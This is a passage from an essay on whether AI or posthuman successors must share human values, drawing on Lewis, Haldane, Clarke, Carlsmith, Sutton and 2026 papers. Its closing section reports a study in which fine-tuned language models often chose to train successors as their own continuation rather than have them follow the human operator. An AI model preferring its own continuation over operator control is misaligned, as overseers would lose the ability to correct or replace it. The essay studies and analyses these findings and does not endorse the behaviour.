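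The theorems also suggest that extreme optimisation is at least half of the problem. Cross and colleagues propose machines that don't always choose the best option, such as *quantilisers*, which pick at random from the top fraction of their options. At the junction, a machine that chose at random between its top two outcomes would crash the trains half the time. That is still unacceptable, but the average human rating would be 0.45 rather than 0. With a million settings and one bad mistake among them, a crash would be very rare.

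### Other people's hearts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that if the argument is right that an heir's values must be almost exactly right, other human beings may not qualify as heirs either.

Moral views that agree about everyday life can disagree about extreme cases. Carlsmith borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander. Utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and religious believers both approve of giving to charity. But if each could rearrange the universe to suit one simplified principle, the utilitarian might fill it with rats on heroin, and the believer with people singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

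Carlsmith says that some of his friends would accept repeating the best experience forever, or living in an experience machine. Yudkowsky uses both futures as examples of value being destroyed, so by his standard these friends might count as paperclip maximisers. Even two people who cared only about pleasure could have slightly different ideas of the perfect pleasure, and each would then regard the other's universe as a waste. Taken to its end, this reasoning implies that people should trust only their present selves, since reading a book or falling in love might change them.

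Carlsmith stresses that this is not Yudkowsky's view. He also thinks a great many people, given such power, would produce something much better than paperclips. But he objects that the general argument gives no reason to stop where Yudkowsky stops. Human beings might come to agree if they thought long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. People resemble one another far more than they resemble a machine, though it is unclear how much resemblance is enough.

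Another reply to the argument is to doubt that any single mind will rearrange everything. The utilitarian and the believer can live on the same street, and if they divided a galaxy, each could have several million stars. Their differences would be disastrous only if one of them controlled the whole universe and pushed a single principle to its limit. If so, the argument supports never giving anyone that much power as strongly as it supports finding an heir with exactly the right values.

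### The humanoids and the Dogs

Williamson's *With Folded Hands* fits the fragility argument very well, although it appeared 62 years earlier. The humanoids keep people safe, healthy and comfortable but deny them freedom, and that one omission spoils nearly everything else, so Underhill would not think he still had 90% of what he wanted. Yudkowsky's second example also occurs in the story, when surgery leaves a man feeling happy with nothing to be happy about.

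The humanoids' world must be worth something, since Underhill's family is alive, conscious and well fed, and most people would choose that over a universe of paperclips. Saying that it contains "almost nothing of worth" would still be too strong.

Simak's *City* is harder to reconcile with the argument. The Dogs have no readiness to fight, no chemistry and not much ambition, so if the parts of human value multiply, their world should score at or near zero. But few readers can have finished the book thinking that world was worthless. Here the parts seem to add rather than multiply, and the ones that remain are good enough.

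Yudkowsky could claim the Dogs as a success for his fifth step, since the Websters and Jenkins spent generations bringing them up, and it is hard to think of a more detailed inheritance. Simak also gave them traits that no one in the book decides to pass on, such as affection, a habit of arguing about old legends, and a liking for company by the fire. But the Dogs also differ from the heirs in Yudkowsky's examples because they aren't trying to maximize anything, which probably matters as much. They want a world without killing, and once they have it they leave plenty of room for everybody else.

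The ants' ever-growing building is the nearest thing in *City* to a planet covered with paperclips. The Dogs can escape it by moving to the cobbly worlds, but a paperclip maximiser would try to take over those worlds too.

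## Whether successors need to share human concerns

According to the fragility argument, heirs have to inherit human values in detail, which is a demanding test. Two easier tests have had supporters for almost a century. Heirs pass the test of *descent* if they come from us, whatever they turn into. They pass the test of *superiority* if they are cleverer, stronger or more conscious than we are, wherever they come from. C. S. Lewis, who taught English literature at Oxford and wrote popular defences of Christianity, gave both views to the same villain.

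### What Weston loves

In Lewis's *Out of the Silent Planet* (1938; online edition, Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2014), a physicist named Weston and his partner Devine, who wants gold, kidnap a philologist named Ransom and take him to Mars. Three intelligent species live there in peace under a spirit called Oyarsa, and they call any rational creature *hnau*. After Weston and Devine kill some of the inhabitants, Oyarsa asks Weston to explain himself.

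Weston expects to die and makes a grand speech, which Ransom translates because Weston speaks the language badly. Weston claims "the right of the higher over the lower" and lists humanity's law, armies and transport. Ransom has no words for most of these, so he tells Oyarsa that people shut some of their own kind in huts, train others to kill the hnau of other lands, and can carry heavy weights very quickly a long way. The translation is very funny, but it is also a fair test of the speech because it replaces each impressive noun with a description of what it refers to. Weston's principle also leaves humanity little ground to object if something higher replaces it, and Oyarsa could destroy him on the spot.

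Weston wants his descendants to fill the universe in "whatever strange form and yet unguessed mentality" they end up with, and he doesn't expect them to resemble him. Ransom explains that Weston has no idea what will happen to these creatures, but that "he wants it to happen very much." Oyarsa then tries to work out what Weston is loyal to.

1. Weston doesn't love the human body, because he accepts that people will need quite different ones to live on other worlds.
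2. He doesn't love the human mind, or he would love it in the Martians, whose minds are of the same kind.
3. He doesn't love particular people, since he would have let Oyarsa kill Ransom.
4. That leaves only descent. Weston loves "no completed creature but the very seed itself".

Weston replies that he hasn't come to chop logic, and that a man's loyalty to humanity is too basic to explain.

Weston could have answered better, because the second step of the argument against him is too quick. A father can love his daughter's wit without loving everyone else who is funny. People also save money for great-grandchildren they will never meet, but they expect those great-grandchildren to be recognisably people. If they learned that the money would go to a clan of cannibals, most would change their wills, even if the cannibals were their own descendants. Weston has promised his loyalty to humanity's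 descendants whatever they become.

Oyarsa counts loyalty to one's kin among the laws that all hnau know, along with pity, straight dealing and shame. Weston has kept only this one, although any reason he could give for it would support the others too. That makes him worse than Devine, who has kept nothing but greed, because "a bent hnau can do more evil than a broken one." Stapledon's Great Brains kept their curiosity in much the same way, and their captives suffered for it.

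Weston plans for people to jump from each dying world to the next. When Oyarsa asks what they will do once all the worlds are dead, Weston has no answer. Oyarsa's own people could have left their cooling planet long ago, but he kept them there, and he is content for them to die out without fear. But when the wish to escape began to spread, he cured some of those who had it and "unbodied", or killed, others.

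In *Perelandra* (1943), Weston says he has outgrown his old belief that humanity "must at all costs contrive to seed itself over a larger area". Lewis mocks that idea, popular in rocketry clubs, in a passage reprinted in LitCharts' *Professor Weston/Weston's Body/The Un-man*. Weston now serves a universal life-force that he thinks matters more than the human race, and he would do anything it told him. Soon afterwards the Devil takes over his body, and Weston has no grounds for refusing him, having decided to obey a greater mind simply because it is greater.

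### The planners and the Head

Lewis made the argument outside fiction in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), a set of lectures. He says that what people call humanity's power over nature always turns out to be some people's power over others, especially over later generations. If one generation learns to decide, through breeding and psychology, what all its descendants will want, it also decides how they will use their machines, however wonderful those machines are.

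The planners, whom Lewis calls the Conditioners, have to choose which values to hand on. Because they regard traditional morality as just another thing they can manufacture, they can't use it to guide the choice and can only follow their impulses. Neither Jorgen nor Jenkins abandoned traditional morality altogether when choosing what their heirs would inherit. Jenkins rejected killing because of other things the Websters had taught him. Lewis allows this kind of correction from inside a moral tradition. He objects to people standing outside the whole of it, though it is doubtful that anyone ever has.

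In *That Hideous Strength* (1945), C. S. Lewis imagined an institute that tries to create humanity's successor. Its scientists keep the severed head of a guillotined man alive with pumped blood. One of them, Filostrato, thinks the Head is the first of a deathless kind of mind, and looks forward to a clean world without trees or birds. He admits to a new recruit that mankind won't share this triumph, because the power will go to a single immortal man. He is wrong even about that, since devils are using the Head as a mouthpiece. Filostrato thinks he has built an heir that descends from humanity and surpasses it, but he never asks whether it cares about anything he cares about.

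### A biologist defends his species

J. B. S. Haldane, a geneticist and a Communist, replied to Lewis in 1946 with *Auld Hornie, F.R.S.*, whose title makes the Devil a Fellow of the Royal Society. It is the first of the two essays in Haldane's *A Scientist Strikes Back*. Haldane compares Lewis's storytelling to Dante's and Milton's, and then corrects Lewis's astronomy. He can't see why a severed head should live longer than one on a body, or suit the Devil better. But he objects mainly to Lewis's "attack on my species".

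1. People can be extremely good or extremely bad without any supernatural help.
2. Societies have had almost every moral code that a society can survive, so no single standard lies behind them all.
3. People can still tell better from worse, just as they can see which of two men is taller without an ideal of perfect height.
4. Each generation can therefore improve on the last by correcting its mistakes, and can create kinds of goodness that nobody had thought of before.

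If Haldane is right, heirs needn't keep present human values exactly, as long as they keep the habit of correcting them. Lewis had written that a wrong sum comes right only when somebody goes back and finds the error. Haldane answers with an equation from his work on mosquitoes:

7009X³ − 7470X² − 7801X + 516 = 0

Haldane guesses that X is 0.06, puts this into a rearranged version of the equation and gets 0.0629. He puts that in and repeats the process until he reaches 0.06261. A mistake along the way does no lasting harm. If he had carelessly written 0.5, his next three answers would have been about −0.061, 0.0624 and 0.0626. He thinks that solving a moral problem, such as how to get on with a colleague, is much like this.

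The comparison is good, but it holds only while the equation stays the same. If somebody halves the equation's last number, the procedure settles just as smoothly on about 0.032, and nothing in the working looks wrong. Similarly, an heir that rewrites its own standards could correct itself for centuries and end up with standards its makers would have hated, which is the same problem that later endorsement has.

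Unlike Weston, however, Haldane thought that the human race might well end without handing on its achievements to any other rational beings, and that people could still make one another happy in the meantime, a view largely compatible with Oyarsa's.

Lewis drafted a reply to Haldane, but it was published only in 1966, after both men had died, and without its last page or two. He said his target was *scientism*, by which he meant treating humanity's survival as the highest moral goal, even if people have to lose the pity, happiness and freedom that make them worth preserving. He doubted that any writer had stated this outright, but he sensed it in Stapledon and in Haldane's own *The Last Judgment* (1927), in which people breed a hardier species to settle Venus. He also acknowledged that Haldane had distanced himself from those settlers. The belief is real, but Lewis seems to have been wrong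 to attribute it to Haldane.

Haldane complained that Lewis's characters were like slugs in a laboratory, with a cabbage on one side and an electric shock on the other. Lewis replied that Haldane had mistaken the poetic justice of romance "for an ethical theorem" (quoted in Lewisiana's *Quotations and Allusions*). Lewis's reply seems fair, but it also applies to Weston, whose capture by the Devil proves nothing about people who admire greater minds.

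Lewis's high opinion of *Childhood's End* is surprising, since the novel ends with humanity's children dissolving into the Overmind. In December 1953 he wrote to Joy Davidman, whom he later married, that it had left him "thoroughly bowled over" and was "AN ABSOLUTE CORKER". From the Heart of Europe's *The Americans who married C.S. Lewis and Arthur C. Clarke* quotes both remarks. He admired Clarke for seeing that something might have a higher claim on people than the survival or happiness of humanity.

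Lewis never thought that humanity had to last. He objected to Weston's putting humanity's survival above everything else. But for Lewis the higher claim belonged to God, whose goodness he took for granted, and Clarke gives the Overmind no visible goodness. Lewis appears to have liked the structure of Clarke's idea more than its details, because he told Davidman that Clarke's picture of the higher state was not very interesting.

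According to the Mythopoeic Society, Clarke wanted to use part of the letter on the British edition. Earlier that year Lewis had declined to debate at the British Interplanetary Society, saying he had nothing to add to what he had already printed. Clarke later wrote that "Neither side converted the other," as quoted in A Pilgrim in Narnia's *A Final Letter from Arthur C. Clarke to C.S. Lewis* (2016).

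### Children of the mind

Engineers later took up the argument. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that machines would match human beings within a century and then surpass them. He called the machines our children because they would inherit our culture, though not our genes. People would live off the machines' work for a while and then fade away, like elderly parents. Moravec thought very little would be lost, since the machines could remember almost everything about us, perhaps down to the workings of individual minds.

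Successors could remember people without caring about what those people cared about. Moravec imagines humanity preserved in an excellent archive, but Stapledon's Great Brains had such an archive and did not share human concerns. Moravec also defines descent very broadly. If anything that human culture produces counts as humanity's child, then so do the killing machines in *Second Variety*.

Daniel Faggella, who writes and broadcasts about AI, puts more weight on superiority. He wants people to build a *worthy successor*, an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it decide the future of life in humanity's place. It must be conscious and keep developing new powers and kinds of value. He compares life to a flame and each species to a torch, and says that what matters is keeping the flame alight. He does not want to rush, because a machine that outdid people at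 everything but felt nothing might put the flame out for good. He would rather have governments cooperate than have companies race.

Faggella's conditions rule out the flies of Regis III and Bostrom's Disneyland with no children. They don't obviously rule out the Great Brains, who were conscious, inventive and cruel. He could reply that such minds aren't morally valuable enough, but he would then need a third condition. It would have to be something like kindness, which would again require heirs to share at least one human concern.

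Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training machines by rewarding them), argues that succession is inevitable. Nobody is in charge of the world, he says, so humanity can't agree on a policy and keep to it. Researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings tend to gain the resources and power. Sutton adds that the successors may be machines or enhanced people, and that humanity can choose how to regard them. He would treat them as offspring and be proud of them. He notes that parents try to give their children good principles without planning their whole lives.

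The last step of this argument is open to doubt. In *The Invincible*, the clever machines lost to the flies because intelligence is more of a burden than an advantage on Regis III. Even if all four steps hold, they show only that something will replace us. Samuelson complained that *Childhood's End* treats an unavoidable ending as a good one, and Sutton's pride in humanity's offspring seems open to the same complaint. Sutton's best answer is the point about parents, but parents who give their children good principles are trying to pass on their own concerns, so his heirs would not be relying on intelligence alone.

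### Three complaints

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warns in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it.

An invented example shows how this could tempt a person who cares only about total happiness. Suppose ten billion people are worth ten billion units of happiness, and a galaxy of blissful machines is worth a million billion. A rushed project has one chance in a thousand of producing that galaxy, and otherwise kills everyone. Its expected value is a thousand billion units, a hundred times what humanity has now, so by this calculation the project should go ahead. A more careful utilitarian would notice that the galaxy will still be there later. If waiting a century raised the odds from one in a thousand to one in two, the expected value would be 500 times higher,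 and the people alive in the meantime would not be killed by a rushed attempt.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about Silicon Valley, argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that calling such views "AI successionism" makes the wish for humanity to be replaced look rarer than it is. Vox defines AI successionists as those who think that AI is "our rightful heir" and that people should hand over the world to it even if they go extinct. According to Torres, many technologists who dislike the idea of alien machines taking over still want posthumans to do so, provided that these are transformed human beings, with enhanced bodies or minds running on computers. On this account, the two groups disagree about whether successors must descend from humans or need only be superior to them, and ordinary people lose in either case.

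Torres distinguishes creating posthumans from replacing everyone else with them. Some people hope to create posthumans without replacing everyone else, but Torres calls this totally implausible because humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources.

That follows only if posthumans don't care about humans. People spend a good deal on retired grandparents and pet cats, even though neither does any work. Whether posthumans would feel anything similar is what's in dispute, so we can't settle it by asking how useful humans are. Some of Torres's evidence is also weak. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that digital minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". That is very different from wanting everybody else to die out, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say he wants that in public.

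Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports from San Francisco that outright successionism exists there but doesn't seem common. The writer Ginevra Lily Davis describes humans as "an intermediary step" and a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. Teslo is more troubled by people who want humanity to survive but would still give up control. One of them, who builds AI at a large company, said that rule by a benevolent machine wasn't his preferred outcome but he could see no other. The essayist Scott Alexander has suggested that people who were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned with human values might simply ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

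Teslo asks at what point most of humanity gets to agree to this, and what would be left of democracy afterwards. This objection would apply even if the AI shared every human concern, because people also want to decide things for themselves, and nobody can do that for them.

An AI that really had inherited human values might agree with Teslo and decline the job. Asimov's Machines did much the same when they shut themselves down, which was considerate, although the Machines still made the decision.

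*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as "the ability to set and get goals" and points out that someone can have it at one level and lack it at another. After a handover to a kindly AI, a woman might still decide to learn the cello and succeed, but no parliament could set a goal for her country unless the AI happened to like it. The paper also holds that people can keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. This lends some support to the case for a handover, but asking an AI to arrange the world as it sees fit leaves the goals to the AI as well.

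### Good neighbours and heirs

Carlsmith instead asks how people should treat minds that don't share their values. He calls the paperclip maximiser Clippy, and wants people to be "nicer than Clippy", which to him means giving some weight to what others want *because* they want it. Wanting to fill the universe with something better than paperclips doesn't make anyone nicer in this sense. A utilitarian with unlimited power might, in theory, kill everyone just as Clippy would, because human bodies are an inefficient way to produce happiness.

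Carlsmith imagines a sect of human beings who love paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and they spend their own money filling their garages with neatly stacked boxes of paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it leaves stamp collectors alone. Carlsmith concludes that people who fear AI are mixing two worries. The first is that machines will kill, steal and overthrow governments, which nearly every moral tradition permits people to resist. The second is that machines will gain power peacefully and use it for things that humans find worthless. He says liberal principles offer much less guidance on this second worry.

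Nobody may torture children, even in a private garage, and Carlsmith would extend that limit to protect digital minds that can suffer. He has no settled answer about who owns what, or whether a state could tax rich beings who love paperclips to help poor ones who love staples.

His argument is a good reason to be decent to strange minds, but it doesn't show that they would make good heirs. The sect is harmless largely because it owns only a few garages and other people own the rest of the town. If it owned the whole town, its neighbours would have nowhere to keep their stamps. A successor is by definition in that position, so its neighbours depend on whether it is nice, and niceness is a human concern that it may not have inherited.

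Oyarsa treats Weston rather as Carlsmith would like. He finds Weston's values appalling and won't let him stay on Mars, but doesn't kill him. He gives the three men food and air for ninety days, and arranges for their ship to disintegrate on the last day so nobody can return in it.

### Which copy is the heir?

*A Structural Framework for Succession* (Shkrob, 2026) shows mathematically why descent often won't settle who the successor is, even though it sounds like a plain matter of fact. Its main examples are AI systems, which people can retrain, copy and delete.

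Suppose a care home's AI companion has a habit of keeping residents' secrets. The framework lists the versions of the system and, for each change, records which features of the new version, if any, descend from the habit in the old one.

1. The company retrains the companion, and the habit has one descendant.
2. It copies the system for a second building, and now there are two.
3. It deletes one of the copies, which leaves one again.

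Shkrob calls a feature *dead* if it has no descendants at some stage, *preserved* if it has exactly one at every stage, and *diluted* if it always has at least one but sometimes more. The habit in the care home counts as diluted, even though only one copy remains, because at one stage two candidates had equal claims.

None of this determines which copy inherits the promises the original made. People or institutions have to make that decision, which Shkrob calls *recognition*. He proves that if two descendants are exact mirror images in the structure, no rule based on the structure alone can accept one and reject the other. In his neatest example, from algebra, x² + 1 has no factors over the real numbers but splits into x − i and x + i over the complex numbers. Swapping these two factors throughout leaves the structure unchanged, so the structure doesn't determine which of them is "the" heir.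 The care home can recognise both copies or neither, but to recognise just one it needs a reason from outside the structure, such as which building the resident lives in.

The proof applies only where the symmetry is exact, and two copies in different buildings would soon have different histories. People must also decide which features to track, which is the hard part. Weston tracked only ancestry, but someone who also tracked pity might look at the same family tree and find that the line had ended generations ago because its members no longer felt pity.

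Shkrob acknowledges a different weakness in how mergers are treated. When two features merge, each has exactly one descendant, so both count as preserved even though the difference between them is gone. By that measure, every child who joins Clarke's Overmind counts as preserved.

### Preferences without a stake

The claim that AI successors would be superior is harder to defend if AI doesn't care about anything. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that present systems have *acquired preferences* but no *inherent values*. A living thing has something to lose because it must keep rebuilding itself or die, a condition biologists call autopoiesis. Evolution has given it layers of quick tests that catch mistakes before they kill it. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can harm it. Heylighen thinks all values grew out of tests like these.

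A language model picks up people's preferences by learning from human writing which answers they approve of, but it doesn't maintain itself. If the power fails, it stops. Heylighen concludes that such a system has no motive to dominate or exterminate anybody and can't suffer. If Heylighen is right, Faggella should not hand the future to anything like it, because it would be neither conscious nor alive in the way Faggella requires.

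The reassuring half of the conclusion is less convincing than the rest. Williamson's humanoids never wanted power for themselves, but an instruction to keep people safe was enough to make them take over whole planets. Heylighen replies that models learn values and knowledge together, from the same texts, so they are unlikely to pursue one instruction to an extreme. This is a reason for hope about ordinary requests, but a weaker one for a system that people keep training after it has learned from those texts.

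It is also unclear how much the origin of a value matters. Most people learned from somebody else that they should queue, or that bullfighting is cruel, and a few will give up a lot for such beliefs. Heylighen would say that these lessons took hold because they were tied to feelings the body already had. That may be true of people, but it doesn't show that the preferences of a being without a body must be weak.

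### What models hand on

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested what models would pass to their successors. They took five openly available models and trained copies of each to hold one of five views about what "I" refers to: the model's *weights* (the numbers that training produces), the single running *instance*, the whole *family* of related models, the model's *goal*, or its *preferences*. They used 1,200 short dialogues for each view, which stated what the model was and when it would end. Another AI checked that none of the dialogues expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment.

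The researchers then gave the models scenarios with choices and sampled the answers to each scenario many times. In one scenario, a model has built a more capable successor and is about to retire. It can train the successor as its own continuation, put it under its own authority, or have it follow the human operator. In another, the model can leave the successor's training material evenly balanced between different views of the self, or raise one view to half of the total.

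| What "I" refers to | Trains successor as its continuation | Has it follow the operator | Favours its own view of the self |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 4% | 96% | – |
| Weights | 11% | 85% | 77% |
| Instance | 10% | 86% | 69% |
| Family | 48% | 43% | 88% |
| Goal | 44% | 46% | 77% |
| Preferences | 43% | 41% | 67% |

A successor can belong to the same family or have the same goal, but it has different weights and runs as a different instance. So the models mostly tried to continue themselves where their view of the self allowed it. This is a problem for Heylighen's claim that such systems lack any drive toward self-preservation. Although the models had read nothing new except definitions, three of the five groups put their own continuation ahead of the operator nearly half the time.

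Hao and Ho tested whether the models' choices favored their own continuation or only the spread of a belief. The models chose between a successor that kept their goal, preferences or family and one that changed it. Some had been trained to identify with the feature in question, and others had not. Across the three features, the trained models kept the original in 94% to 98% of answers, which is strong evidence that their choices favored more than the spread of the belief. But untrained models also kept their preferences 98% of the time, so the training can't explain the whole result.

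The answers also show only what the models chose from a short list of options in imaginary situations, with no real successor to build. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the figures would vary if they repeated the training.

Oyarsa would have recognised the family group, which minded less what its descendants were like as long as there would be some. In an earlier test, Hao and Ho asked the models to approve the permanent loss of one thing at a time. The models that thought of themselves as a family became 27 percentage points more likely to refuse a proposal that would end their line, but between 17 and 35 points *less* likely to refuse one that would replace their weights, their goal or their preferences, or shut down the running copy.
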